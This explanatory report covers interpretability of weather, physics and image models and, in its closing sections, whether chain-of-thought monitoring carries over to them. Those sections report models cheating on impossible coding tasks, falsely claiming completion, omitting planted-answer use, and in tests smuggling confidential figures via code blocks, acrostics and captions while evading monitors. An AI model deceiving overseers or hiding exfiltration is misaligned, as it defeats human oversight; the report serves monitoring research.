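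These rates are useful for comparing conditions but can't be read as probabilities. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 40% of transcripts would be flagged. The rate on ordinary coding sessions was only 4%, so such errors must be much rarer. But on a blackmail scenario, the descriptions flagged fewer transcripts than Claude's own writing did. Šekrst and Geld add that the method might be detecting prompts that look artificial, rather than a belief about being tested.

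### What a weather model can't supply

A natural language autoencoder for a language model can start from a copy of that model, which already writes English and uses the activations under study. GraphCast, a weather model, can't provide such a copy because it doesn't generate text. Developers would have to use a separate language model as the verbalizer and train another network to turn its text back into GraphCast's activations. They would also need summaries to start training, and these would probably come from captions, so they would describe the weather rather than the model.

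Li and colleagues found that verbalization can fail even between two language models, and even when the verbalizer is trained on the other model's activations. They trained Ministral 8B to answer questions from Llama's activations. On the same six kinds of factual question, it averaged about 8%, compared with 61% when Llama read its own activations from the same layer. They tested only one layer and one pair of models, and the questions differed from those in training.

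Golkar and colleagues connected protein models to language models more successfully, but they trained their adapters on labelled examples. An activation oracle also needs labels, and for a non-linguistic model someone has to decide where to get them.

The amount of data is another obstacle. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every mesh node in one layer of GraphCast would take about 20 million tokens for a single six-hour step. A practical verbalizer would have to combine many activations before putting them into words.

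### An oracle for an image generator

Yamamoto and colleagues built an oracle that deals with several of these problems. Their target was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of 28 steps. It takes a written prompt, so it isn't fully non-linguistic, but it writes no reasoning. The oracle is a separate language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had not previously been trained on the generator's activations.

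At each step, the generator represents the image as a 32 × 32 grid of patches, with 1,536 numbers for each patch, or about 1.6 million numbers at every layer. A projector, which serves as the language adapter, reduces each patch to 768 numbers and then combines neighbouring patches in two stages, shrinking the grid first to 16 × 16 and then to 8 × 8. A final linear layer converts each of the 64 remaining patches into a list of 4,096 numbers, the size Llama uses. The program rescales these lists and puts them in place of 64 placeholders at the start of the question.

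For training, they generated images from 500,000 prompts and recorded the activations for each. GPT-5.6 Luna then wrote 2,499,010 questions with answers, about five per image. Two of the five were about information in the prompt, and the other three were about details the prompt left open. For example, the prompt "capital letter a" doesn't specify a colour, so one question asks for the colour and the answer is dark green.

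The oracle could answer many such questions by guessing, and training on them would teach it to rely on its language prior. To limit this, Luna also tried to answer each image-specific question without seeing the prompt or the image, and the program discarded the questions Luna could guess with enough confidence. Only the projector learned during the first 1,000 training steps, which kept Llama from learning to ignore the placeholders while their contents were still meaningless. Steps 6, 13 and 21 each had a separate oracle, which took about nine days to train on a single graphics processor.

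They tested the oracles on 6,000 questions about 1,000 new images. In one control the oracle received no activations, and in another it received activations shuffled between questions. They also decoded the partly formed image at the same step and showed it to a vision-language model, Llama 3.2 11B Vision. These are the results at step 6, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Source of the answer | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
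|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision model with the partly formed image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with the correct activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The oracle can guess more than a third of the unprompted details without any activations, so its score of 66.6% on its own overstates how much it reads from them. But shuffling the activations lowers its score by 29 percentage points, which is strong evidence that its answers depend on the particular image. BioReason, the disease predictor that made little use of its DNA vectors, lost no accuracy under a similar test.

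The oracle also beat the vision model at steps 13 and 21. Part of its advantage may come from its training on millions of these questions, while the vision model was not built to read half-finished images. A vision model trained on the same questions and the decoded images would be a fairer comparison.

For details stated in the prompt, an ordinary language model that read the prompt got roughly 80% to 90% right, so the oracle is a poor substitute for reading the prompt. For details the prompt didn't state, the oracle did better than a vision model that had both the prompt and the partly formed image, so it must have read something from the activations that the prompt doesn't contain.

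Some properties were readable earlier than others. Between steps 6 and 21, accuracy improved little on layout, lighting and viewpoint, but much more on colour, clothing and texture. This fits the idea that the generator determines the broad scene before the details. But Yamamoto and colleagues warn that a low early score could also mean that the oracle can't read information that is already present.

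All the training answers describe either the prompt or the finished image. The oracle can learn to report that the letter will be dark green, but no example trains it to explain why. The direct translator and the human simulator from the vault example would give the same answers here, because the labels come from looking at the result.

A similar oracle for GraphCast could learn to report from an early activation that a storm will turn north on the third day. This would be of limited use, since GraphCast runs so fast that the full track is soon available anyway. An early report is more useful when an overseer wants to stop a process, such as the generation of a harmful image, before it finishes.

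### Steering the generator through the oracle

Yamamoto and colleagues next tested whether the oracle's answers correspond to states that affect the image. They chose an attribute, such as "pencil sketch", and wrote questions with a desired and an undesired answer. They then trained a small set of extra weights in the generator to make the oracle prefer the desired answer, while the oracle itself stayed fixed. For each question, the loss is

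L = log(1 + exp(ℓ⁻ − ℓ⁺))

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token that the oracle gives to the desired and undesired answers. Another term discourages changes to the rest of the image.

If the oracle relied on accidental patterns in the activations, this training could satisfy the oracle without producing anything like a pencil sketch. The researchers compared this training with Concept Sliders, which learns a change from a pair of text phrases, and with the same training applied through the vision model. They tested eight attributes on 32 prompts each. A method could succeed by replacing the whole picture, so they limited the average visual change, as measured by DreamSim.

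| Method | Success at limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| Oracle | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

The oracle's lead was largest at the tightest limit, but even there it failed more often than it succeeded. It did worse than both alternatives at giving images a plain, minimal composition (0.31, against 0.44 for Concept Sliders and 0.41 for the vision model). The researchers chose each method's steering strength on the same prompts they used to report its success, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the images, with no check against human judgements.

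Steering provides causal evidence that the question-and-answer test lacks. When training pushes the generator into states that the oracle describes as a pencil sketch, the finished image often becomes a pencil sketch, so the oracle's words are connected to something that affects the output. Steering still doesn't explain why an ordinary image came out as it did, because the experiment creates a new cause for the sketch rather than finding the original one.

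### Finding the parts behind an attribute

The last set of experiments comes closer to explaining how the generator works. Attribution patching estimates how much each part of a network contributes to a difference between two outputs. Yamamoto and colleagues made pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. For each of 1,375 components c, mostly attention heads and small internal networks, they calculated

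score(c) = [w_c(red) − w_c(blue)] · g_c

Here w_c is the component's output in each case, and g_c is the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that output would move the oracle from "blue" towards "red". They averaged the gradient over 32 points between the two inputs to make the estimate more stable. A component scores highly if its output differs between the two images in a direction that moves the oracle towards "red".

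These scores only estimate each component's influence on the oracle's answer, so the researchers tested them on the generator. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components in one image with those from the other and checked whether the attribute changed in the finished picture. Across five attributes, swapping four components succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for components chosen through the vision model and 8% for random ones. With 32 components, the figures were 86%, 60% and 13%.

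Some components, especially in the first block, scored highly for every attribute and seem to matter for image generation in general. To check for more specific roles, the researchers trained extra weights on only eight components at a time. This succeeded in 34% of images when the components were chosen for the target attribute, 17% when they were chosen for a different attribute, and 8% when they were chosen at random.

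This supports a causal explanation better than the oracle's answers alone, because the final test changes the generator and examines the resulting image. An overseer could use the method to find which parts of a weather model turn a storm north, then swap their outputs between two forecasts to confirm it. But the method only identifies those parts, and the swap doesn't by itself show what they encode or compute.

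Yamamoto and colleagues trained their oracles on one version of one generator and did not repeat the training from different random starting points. No one has yet tested whether the approach would work on a model that takes no text as input.

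## Finding physical concepts inside weather and physics models

Yamamoto and colleagues could change the colour of a door by swapping parts of an image generator, but the swaps didn't show what those parts encoded. Other researchers have looked for recognisable concepts inside weather and physics models without using a language model. Software sorts the models' activations or turns them into maps, and a person names what they show. The names can reflect that person's expectations but not a language model's prior.

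### Splitting GraphCast's activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many rarely active features. MacMillan and Ouellette trained one on activations from the eighth of 16 processor layers in the weather model GraphCast. They ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly state in 40 years of reanalysis data and recorded the activations at every mesh node, which gave them 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers.

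The autoencoder approximates each list v as a weighted sum of learned patterns:

v ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆ + b

Each w is a pattern of 512 numbers, the matching α is the strength of that pattern at the node, and b is a constant offset. The autoencoder keeps the 32 largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the patterns so that the sum is as close as possible to v. The limit of 32 makes training favour patterns that recur often in the data. Without it, the autoencoder could reproduce v in countless ways.

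The training uses no weather terms, so it produces only a numbered list of features. Someone then has to work out what each one responds to.

### How a feature gets its name

The simplest way to interpret a feature is to map where and when it is active. Feature 356 was active over rainforests in the daytime, and feature 1710 followed the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year. The sea ice feature is surprising because GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. However, many things in the Arctic change with the seasons, and MacMillan and Ouellette point out that they have shown only a correlation. They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, and its features had daily and yearly cycles too, because the weather data has them. A yearly cycle in a feature is therefore weak evidence that GraphCast has learned anything.

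They used a more systematic method for tropical cyclones. They took cyclone outlines for 2019 to 2021 from an existing dataset of weather maps. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict from that feature alone whether a mesh node lay inside a cyclone. Feature 3243 did best, with the F1 score of 0.48 mentioned earlier. If misses and false alarms were equally common, its classifier would have found 48% of the cyclone nodes, and 48% of the nodes it flagged would have been in a cyclone. That is a good result when nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to one. On maps, the feature followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

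The label "tropical cyclone" therefore means that feature 3243 matched people's outlines of cyclones better than any other feature. The feature might still respond to something simpler that cyclones share, such as strong rotation.

### Making a hurricane stronger

To find out what the feature does, MacMillan and Ouellette changed it while GraphCast was forecasting Ida. The forecast started from 28 August 2021, when the storm was strengthening quickly, and ran for 40 steps, or ten days. At every step they multiplied the strength of feature 3243 by 1 + γ, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5, and left the other features unchanged. They also added back the part of each activation that the autoencoder had not reproduced, so that the autoencoder's errors would not affect the forecast.

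Larger values of γ strengthened the hurricane and smaller ones weakened it. At the largest value the storm grew out of control, but at the others it kept roughly the same path and died out over land. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push from the pressure difference should roughly balance two outward forces:

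g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a given pressure level, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind around it, g is gravity and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. For moderate changes to the feature, the wind speeds calculated from the pressure field matched those GraphCast predicted, so the feature affects wind and pressure in about the right proportion. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that the later layers might have corrected an unrealistic change, in which case the match would be little evidence about the feature itself.

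This is much better evidence than a caption, because the forecast changed when the feature did. But multiplying a feature has no effect where its strength is zero, so the experiment couldn't test whether the feature would create a cyclone in calm weather. The paper also doesn't report the effect of scaling an unrelated feature, which would show how specific the result is to this one.

Ida would be a good case for investigating GraphCast's errors, since Gu and Last found that the model's forecast lags behind as the storm deepens. If feature 3243 was also weak at that point, the problem probably arises before the eighth layer. If the feature was strong but the forecast was still weak, it would be better to look in the later layers.

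### How well the cyclone label holds up

Liu and colleagues trained new autoencoders with the same settings and compared their features with three properties of cyclones at 2,115 moments from 2018 and 2019. In their main autoencoder, feature 613 best matched position.

| Property | Measure | Typical value for feature 613 | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | F1 overlap with the cyclone | 0.512 | 18.5 |
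| Pressure pattern around the storm | Rank correlation | 0.644 | 59.5 |
| Intensity | Feature strength minus storm intensity, each on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.180 | 703.1 |

The last column gives the effective number of features that share the score for each property. This number is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is feature i's share of the property's total score. It would be 10 if ten features had equal shares and 1 if a single feature had the whole score. Every cyclone property is spread across more than one feature, and intensity is spread especially widely.

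Feature 613 measures storm intensity poorly. Its typical reading was 0.18 too high, so its typical error was at least 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a feature that always read zero. The scaling may explain some of this error, because it depends on the most extreme storms in the sample. Still, a feature can strongly affect a storm's intensity, as feature 3243 did, without measuring it reliably.

The label also fits some stages of a storm better than others. When Hurricane Dorian was forming in 2019, feature 613 was weak and covered only part of the storm. Its overlap with the storm reached 0.846 on 1 September, when the hurricane was mature, and fell again as the storm weakened. An overseer who wanted early warning of a hurricane would therefore get little help from this feature.

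To see how much their results depended on chance, Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points. The best position feature scored between 0.345 and 0.512, and its lead over the second-best ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one autoencoder, different features best matched the position and the pressure pattern. A researcher who had trained only that autoencoder might have found no obvious cyclone feature.

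The feature numbers are also arbitrary. Feature 1710, which tracked Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder, is the second-best match for cyclones in Liu and colleagues' main one. The broader arrangement did recur across all five autoencoders, with several features relating to each property and a few of them relating to both position and pressure pattern. A label therefore describes how one autoencoder divides up GraphCast's activations. Liu and colleagues didn't change any features, so they can't say whether GraphCast uses the ones they found.

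### Reading a half-finished forecast

Another method produces weather maps directly, so researchers don't have to name features. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* applies it to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, which uses a coarser grid. The researchers take the activations after a chosen layer, skip the later layers and pass them to the model's own decoder, which turns the activations into a weather map.

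The danger is that training only taught the decoder to read activations from the final layer. An earlier layer may hold the same information in a different arrangement, and the decoder would misread it. When the researchers tried this directly, they got maps with impossibly large values and patterns in the shape of the model's internal grid. They therefore trained a translator for each layer, which estimates the final activations from the earlier ones:

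x_final ≈ Wx + b

The same W and b apply everywhere on the globe. For GraphCast, they trained the translators on 1,170 forecasts from 2020.

With translators, the maps became more accurate after nearly every layer. All three models formed large-scale patterns first and added finer detail later. Pressure patterns were fairly accurate early on, while humidity improved most towards the end. Wind and pressure were already close to their natural balance at large scales in the early layers, and became more balanced at smaller scales in later layers.

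GraphCast produced a rough forecast even when the researchers skipped all 16 processor layers. For most variables, its error was 30% to 70% of the error from assuming the weather wouldn't change. Its predicted changes in the height of the 500-millibar pressure level correlated at 0.82 with those in the full forecast. This is surprising because the mesh nodes can't exchange information without the processor layers. The researchers conclude that the encoder and decoder do part of the forecasting.

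The translator may account for part of this result, though. It learns to predict the final activations, and the input contains two states six hours apart. Even a simple formula could use those states to estimate where a weather system is heading. Fitting the same kind of translator to the raw input would help show how much the translator contributes.

The translator could also exaggerate the progression from coarse to fine. It learns by minimising squared error, so it will tend to blur details that it can't predict, just as GraphCast blurs its long-range forecasts. An early map might look smooth because the details aren't there yet, or because they are in a form that the translator can't decode. The researchers acknowledge that the method would be fundamentally limited if the model had features that no such translation could map.

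An overseer could use these maps to find the layer at which a storm's predicted position shifts, then examine that layer more closely. But the maps show only the variables that the decoder outputs. Sea ice isn't one of them, so intermediate decoding would not show it even if GraphCast tracks it internally.

### Tracing a storm back through Aurora

*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* found that storms don't form a separate group in the model's representations. But it tested a small version of Aurora on only 17 stormy days and 30 calm ones over the United States in 2005. The result was unstable because there were so few storms and they followed such different tracks, so it doesn't show that Aurora lacks a concept of a storm.

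The researchers also used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the model's representation of Europe during the Great Storm of 1987 back to the input. This method divides each activation among the values that produced it, one layer at a time. The resulting maps highlighted the storm's centre and fronts. In a comparison case, they mostly highlighted fixed features such as the mountains of Scandinavia.

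The researchers tested the maps by masking the 1% of North Atlantic grid points with the highest relevance. The mean squared change in Aurora's pressure forecast for Europe was 3.31 times as large as when they masked a random 1%, so the typical change in pressure was about 1.8 times as large (√3.31). This confirms that the highlighted points affect the forecast, but random points are an easy comparison because most of them fall on ordinary weather. Masking points that a person had circled around the storm on a map might have changed the forecast as much. The researchers also tested only one storm.

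### Adding a vortex to a simulation

Researchers can also start with a concept and look for a matching direction in the activations. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, did this with Walrus, a model trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They used simulations of fluid layers sliding past each other, 18 of which formed vortices and 10 of which stayed smooth. The vortex direction is the difference between the average activations in the two groups:

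Δ = average(vortex) − average(smooth)

They then added or subtracted a multiple of Δ in the last layer before the decoder while Walrus ran a new simulation. Subtracting Δ removed vortices, but this is weak evidence on its own because Walrus predicts how each state will change, so an intervention that suppressed all change would also keep the starting flow smooth. Adding Δ made vortices appear in flows that would otherwise have stayed smooth, which is a better test.

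The same method gave a direction that made the boundary between fluids more or less blurred, as diffusion does, and another that made a simulation run faster or slower. The vortex direction also worked on other systems. In a simulated chemical reaction, where a fluid vortex has no meaning, it turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned a general concept of rotation.

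The researchers judged these results by looking at plots and report no comparison with random directions of the same size. Some of the altered flows were also physically odd. When a flow was far from forming a vortex, the push needed to create one badly distorted the pressure and velocity. In one test, subtracting Δ reversed the pressure pattern when it should have flattened it. Averaging Δ over space avoided this reversal.

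Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates a real vortex or just changes the output to look like one. Because they made the change right before the decoder, the second possibility is hard to rule out. Making the same change in an earlier layer would be more informative, since the model would then have to compute the consequences.

### When a concept needs many directions

Some concepts can't be controlled by changing one direction in a model's activations. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from video by predicting hidden parts of it. In clips of a moving ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers but could read its direction of motion reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

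To count the dimensions involved, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took 40 to 50 rounds for motion direction at that depth and up to 80 near the output. It took about 20 rounds for telling physically possible videos from impossible ones.

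They then tried to change the motion direction that the activations encoded. Changing one probe direction left the decoded motion more than 80° from the target, which is little better than the 90° average error of a random angle. Changing all the probe directions together brought it within half a degree. They measured success by what a probe decoded afterwards, so this experiment doesn't show whether the change affects what the model goes on to do.

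Researchers check explanations with removal tests, but these tests can fail when dozens of directions carry the same concept. An overseer might remove one direction, see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the contrast with Walrus comes from differences in training data and objectives. The experiments also had different goals, since Fear and colleagues tried to increase or decrease rotation, while Joseph and colleagues aimed for an exact angle. And unless Fear and colleagues averaged it over space, their "single direction" had separate values for every position in the simulation, so it could change a great deal at once.

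*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) found physical quantities in models that generate video. Probes could read the strength of gravity from the activations much better than from the compressed video that the models take as input. The information was concentrated around the moving object, in 1% to 2% of the image patches. They also report that injecting a probe's direction can reverse the way a generated ball rolls. This is more convincing than a changed probe reading because the effect appears in the video itself.

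### What the unnamed features might contain

Changing a feature inside the model and watching the forecast gives overseers causal evidence, which a caption can't provide. But someone first has to think of the concept or recognise it on a map. For example, users of the tool that Tempest and colleagues built for exploring GraphCast start by circling a known weather feature. When the researchers circled a trough of low pressure over North America, the tool found a pattern in the activations that also appeared at other troughs and moved with them the next day. That pattern would be worth testing with an intervention, but they found it only because they knew what a trough was.

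MacMillan and Ouellette also looked for a feature that matched atmospheric blocking, in which an area of high pressure stays in place and diverts passing storms. The best candidate had an F1 score of only 0.1. Blocking is the closest of the concepts they looked for to the weakening ridge in the earlier example of a storm turning north. GraphCast may spread the concept over many features, represent it in a way that doesn't match people's outlines, or not represent it at all. Without a feature to hold steady, an overseer can't use this method to test whether the ridge caused the turn.

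Neither MacMillan and Ouellette nor Liu and colleagues report what share of GraphCast's features have no recognisable meaning. MacMillan and Ouellette discuss about a dozen of their 4,096 features as examples and describe the most active daily ones as a mix of interpretable and less interpretable. Liu and colleagues could calculate all three cyclone scores for 3,589 features, but a feature can have these scores without having a recognisable meaning.

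Even a small share of unlabelled features could matter, because 32 features are active at every node. If people could label 90% of the features, and each active feature independently had a 90% chance of being labelled, all 32 would have labels at only about 3% of nodes (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). The part of each activation that the autoencoder can't reproduce has no label either, and it still affects the forecast.

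Some of the most important errors could be in the unlabelled features. If GraphCast relied on an accidental pattern in its training data, that pattern might not correspond to any physical concept, so a meteorologist would be unlikely to recognise it. MacMillan and Ouellette found some features that follow the layout of GraphCast's mesh and often have nothing to do with the weather. They could spot these because the mesh is easy to see on a map, but other shortcuts might be harder to see.

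Researchers can measure how much the unlabelled features matter without working out what they mean. They could switch them all off at once and compare the effect with that of switching off equally active labelled features. If switching off the unlabelled features barely changed the predicted storm tracks, an overseer could reasonably concentrate on the labelled ones. If it changed the tracks a lot, monitoring only the labelled features could miss a serious error.

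## Whether chain-of-thought monitoring has a counterpart

Someone who reads a language model's chain of thought can find a problem that nobody expected, whereas someone who searches a weather model's activations has to decide first which concepts to look for. Korbak and colleagues point out that reading the reasoning is useful even when a model isn't misbehaving, because it can reveal a bug in a test or show that the model has recognised that it is being tested. Chain-of-thought monitoring would have a real counterpart for a non-linguistic model only if the model left a record that people could read without deciding beforehand what to look for.

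### Four premises behind the method

Korbak and colleagues give two main reasons why a chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour. On hard tasks a model has to write its reasoning out, and on easier ones it often does so anyway. Together with the ways they expect monitoring to fail, their account implies four premises:

- necessity: hard tasks force the model to reason through the text
- readability: people can understand the text, because the model learned to write from human text
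- influence: the text affects the output
- no pressure to look good: training hasn't rewarded the text for its appearance

The transformer architecture forces any long enough chain of reasoning steps to pass through text at some point. A transformer computes each word in a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To work further on a result from a high layer, the model has to write something down and read it back in at the lowest layer. But Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning.

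A model's chain of thought is readable because of pretraining, and training that rewards only correct answers could make it less readable. In earlier experiments with such rewards, models drifted away from legible English. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the reasoning text and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the reasoning may have little influence on the answer.

Whether a model's chain of thought reveals misbehavior depends on what developers reward. If they score only the final answer, the chain of thought can contain things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. If they also reward the chain of thought for its style or content, the model may learn to leave those things out and cheat anyway. Scoring only the answer can also have this effect indirectly, because the same weights produce both texts and a habit learned for the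 answer can spread to the chain of thought.

### How much a monitor gains from the text

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured what the chain of thought adds to monitoring. They gave reasoning models tasks where they knew some fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem that was impossible to solve honestly. A monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, then had to work out that fact from the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or all of these together.

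They score the monitor by

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of real cases that it flags and TNR is the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and 10% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports this advantage in almost every setting across 13 evaluations and 24 environments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception because its actions were relatively revealing and its chain of thought was the least revealing of the models tested. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

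Several results fit the four premises. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The monitor missed real cases in tasks where the tools were broken and the model only had to lie that it had finished, which takes little reasoning. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for a chain of thought that made its later actions hard to predict, the text became much shorter, sometimes just filler words such as "Weasel".

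Guan and colleagues also treat a monitor that sees only actions and answers as a baseline for how much monitoring would still be possible if language models stopped reasoning in words. Overseers of a weather model start from that baseline because they see only the forecast, so a counterpart to a chain of thought has to help them monitor the model better than the forecast alone does.

### Monitoring without a full explanation

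Even a language model's own reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They cite an experiment in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models also correct mistakes without saying so. For example, a model might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16 and then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later, so the written steps can't be how it got the answer.

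Barez and colleagues are particularly worried about driving. They imagine a car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the car's chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers would look for a fault in detection, when the fault was in classification. They found 27 recent papers on autonomous systems with a chain of thought, and 17 of these presented the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model.

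This is a good argument against using a chain of thought to diagnose a fault, but monitoring requires less. A monitor only has to detect a particular property, such as an attempt to steal data, and it may still do so when other steps in the text are irrelevant or invented. Copying a planted answer also takes almost no reasoning, so those experiments mostly test what models mention. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* accepts that text written after the fact is untrustworthy. It proposes that developers first show that a model can't carry out some dangerous task when its chain of thought is removed, then monitor the chain of thought for signs of that task.

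### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

That plan depends on models continuing to need their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, lists a decrease in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on an extended version of Guan and colleagues' tests. Astra's chain of thought was less revealing at most lengths, mainly because it was shorter, more often empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra.

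Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, but this isn't entirely reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of code, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and picture captions.

Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. It complied in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, it wrote a readable description of sunlight crossing a wooden desk, which had nothing to do with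 the answer, and then answered correctly.

OpenAI's most worrying results come from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning a task needs inside unrelated text, and is fairly confident that training didn't directly reward the chain of thought to any significant degree. So a chain of thought can become less useful even when developers avoid directly rewarding it.

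Changes in architecture could further reduce models' need to write out their reasoning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes the looped transformer, a design OpenAI used in part of Astra. It passes information through the same block of layers several times without producing any text in between. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

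### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are an original analysis based on how each system works and on the experiments described so far.

| Candidate | Necessity | Readability | Influence | No pressure to look good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions and language adapters | No | Yes | No | No, they learn from people's descriptions |
| Driving rationales | No | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely, most models learn from reference reasons |
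| Verbalized activations | No | Yes | The activations do, the words don't | Partly |
| Rollout states | Yes, between steps | Yes, as maps | Yes | Partly, they learn to match an archive |
| Denoising steps | Yes, between steps | Partly, early ones are noisy | Yes | Mostly |
| Latent reasoning decoded into text | On some tasks | Yes, once decoded | The latent states do, the words don't | No, the model also learns to write reference reasons |

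Captions and language adapters meet only the requirement that the text be readable. A forecasting model would make the same forecast without the language model attached. The rationales that driving models write can influence the trajectory, but experiments that edited the rationales found that the effect is usually weak and doesn't always depend on what the words mean.

Verbalized activations are a less clear case, because the description is not part of the computation it describes. A verbalizer could still work as a monitor. The words' influence on the computation matters mainly as evidence that they reflect it, and other evidence could replace it. For example, the oracle for an image generator passed a steering test that connected its answers to the finished picture. Training that rewards rebuilding the activation also puts less pressure on the descriptions to please a reader, although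 verbalizers usually start by imitating summaries that another model wrote.

### A ten-day forecast read as a trace

GraphCast's rollout comes closest to meeting all four premises. The argument here is also original analysis, based on Lam and colleagues' description of the model. A ten-day forecast consists of 40 predicted states, six hours apart. If Xₖ is the state after k steps and G is the whole network, then

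Xₖ₊₁ = G(Xₖ, Xₖ₋₁)

GraphCast also receives inputs that anyone can calculate or look up, such as incoming sunlight. It discards the activations at its mesh nodes after each step, so one step can affect the next only through the predicted states. A chain of thought gives a weaker guarantee, because a language model writing its tenth word can also use activations stored from the first nine.

Suppose the hurricane in the earlier example turns north at step 10, 60 hours into the forecast. GraphCast computed that turn from the states after steps 8 and 9. If the ridge is still strong in both states, an overseer can reject any explanation in which the ridge had already weakened. If the ridge has weakened by then, the explanation remains possible, and the overseer can restore the ridge in those two states and rerun the forecast from there. This is equivalent to editing a chain of thought, and GraphCast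 is certain to compute the next step from the edited states.

GraphCast's states are readable for a different reason than a chain of thought is. Training compared the model's predictions with temperatures, winds and pressures in the reanalysis archive, so every number has a physical meaning and a unit. A looped transformer also feeds its results back into itself, but training doesn't tie the intermediate results to quantities people measure. A person still couldn't read all of GraphCast's output, since 40 states contain about 9.4 billion numbers. Software would have to pick out storms, fronts and anything physically odd.

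GraphCast must produce intermediate states to forecast further ahead because it can predict only six hours in one pass. Its developers set that limit, whereas a language model's ability to work without written reasoning can grow unnoticed during training. A model that predicted 24 hours at a time would produce only ten states for the same ten-day forecast, leaving four times as much weather hidden between one state and the next.

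Each state shows what GraphCast predicts but not why. The turn at step 10 happens inside a single pass through the encoder, 16 processor layers and the decoder. A model that responded to the ridge could produce the same 40 maps as one that had learned where storms usually turn at that latitude and season. The whole forecast takes 640 processor layers (40 × 16), and the trace shows the result only after every sixteenth. Intermediate decoding can produce rough maps from the layers in between, but these don't show the reasons for a prediction either.

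A weather model could also pass information between steps in a form that nobody sees. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast over as many as 12 steps at a time, which could in principle teach it to store useful information in differences too small to show up on a map. An overseer could test for this by smoothing each state slightly before feeding it back. Smoothing would change the forecast even if the model stored nothing this way, because small differences grow in realistic weather models, so the overseer would need to compare the change with the effect of the same smoothing in a physics-based model.

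Training rewards each of GraphCast's intermediate states for resembling the archive, including its errors and overly weak storms, but not for pleasing a reader. A chain of thought can reveal more than the answer because developers often don't score it. GraphCast has no unscored intermediate steps, since every intermediate state is itself a forecast. In Guan and colleagues' terms, reading a rollout is closer to monitoring actions than to monitoring a chain of thought, so the advantage they measured for reading reasoning may not carry over.

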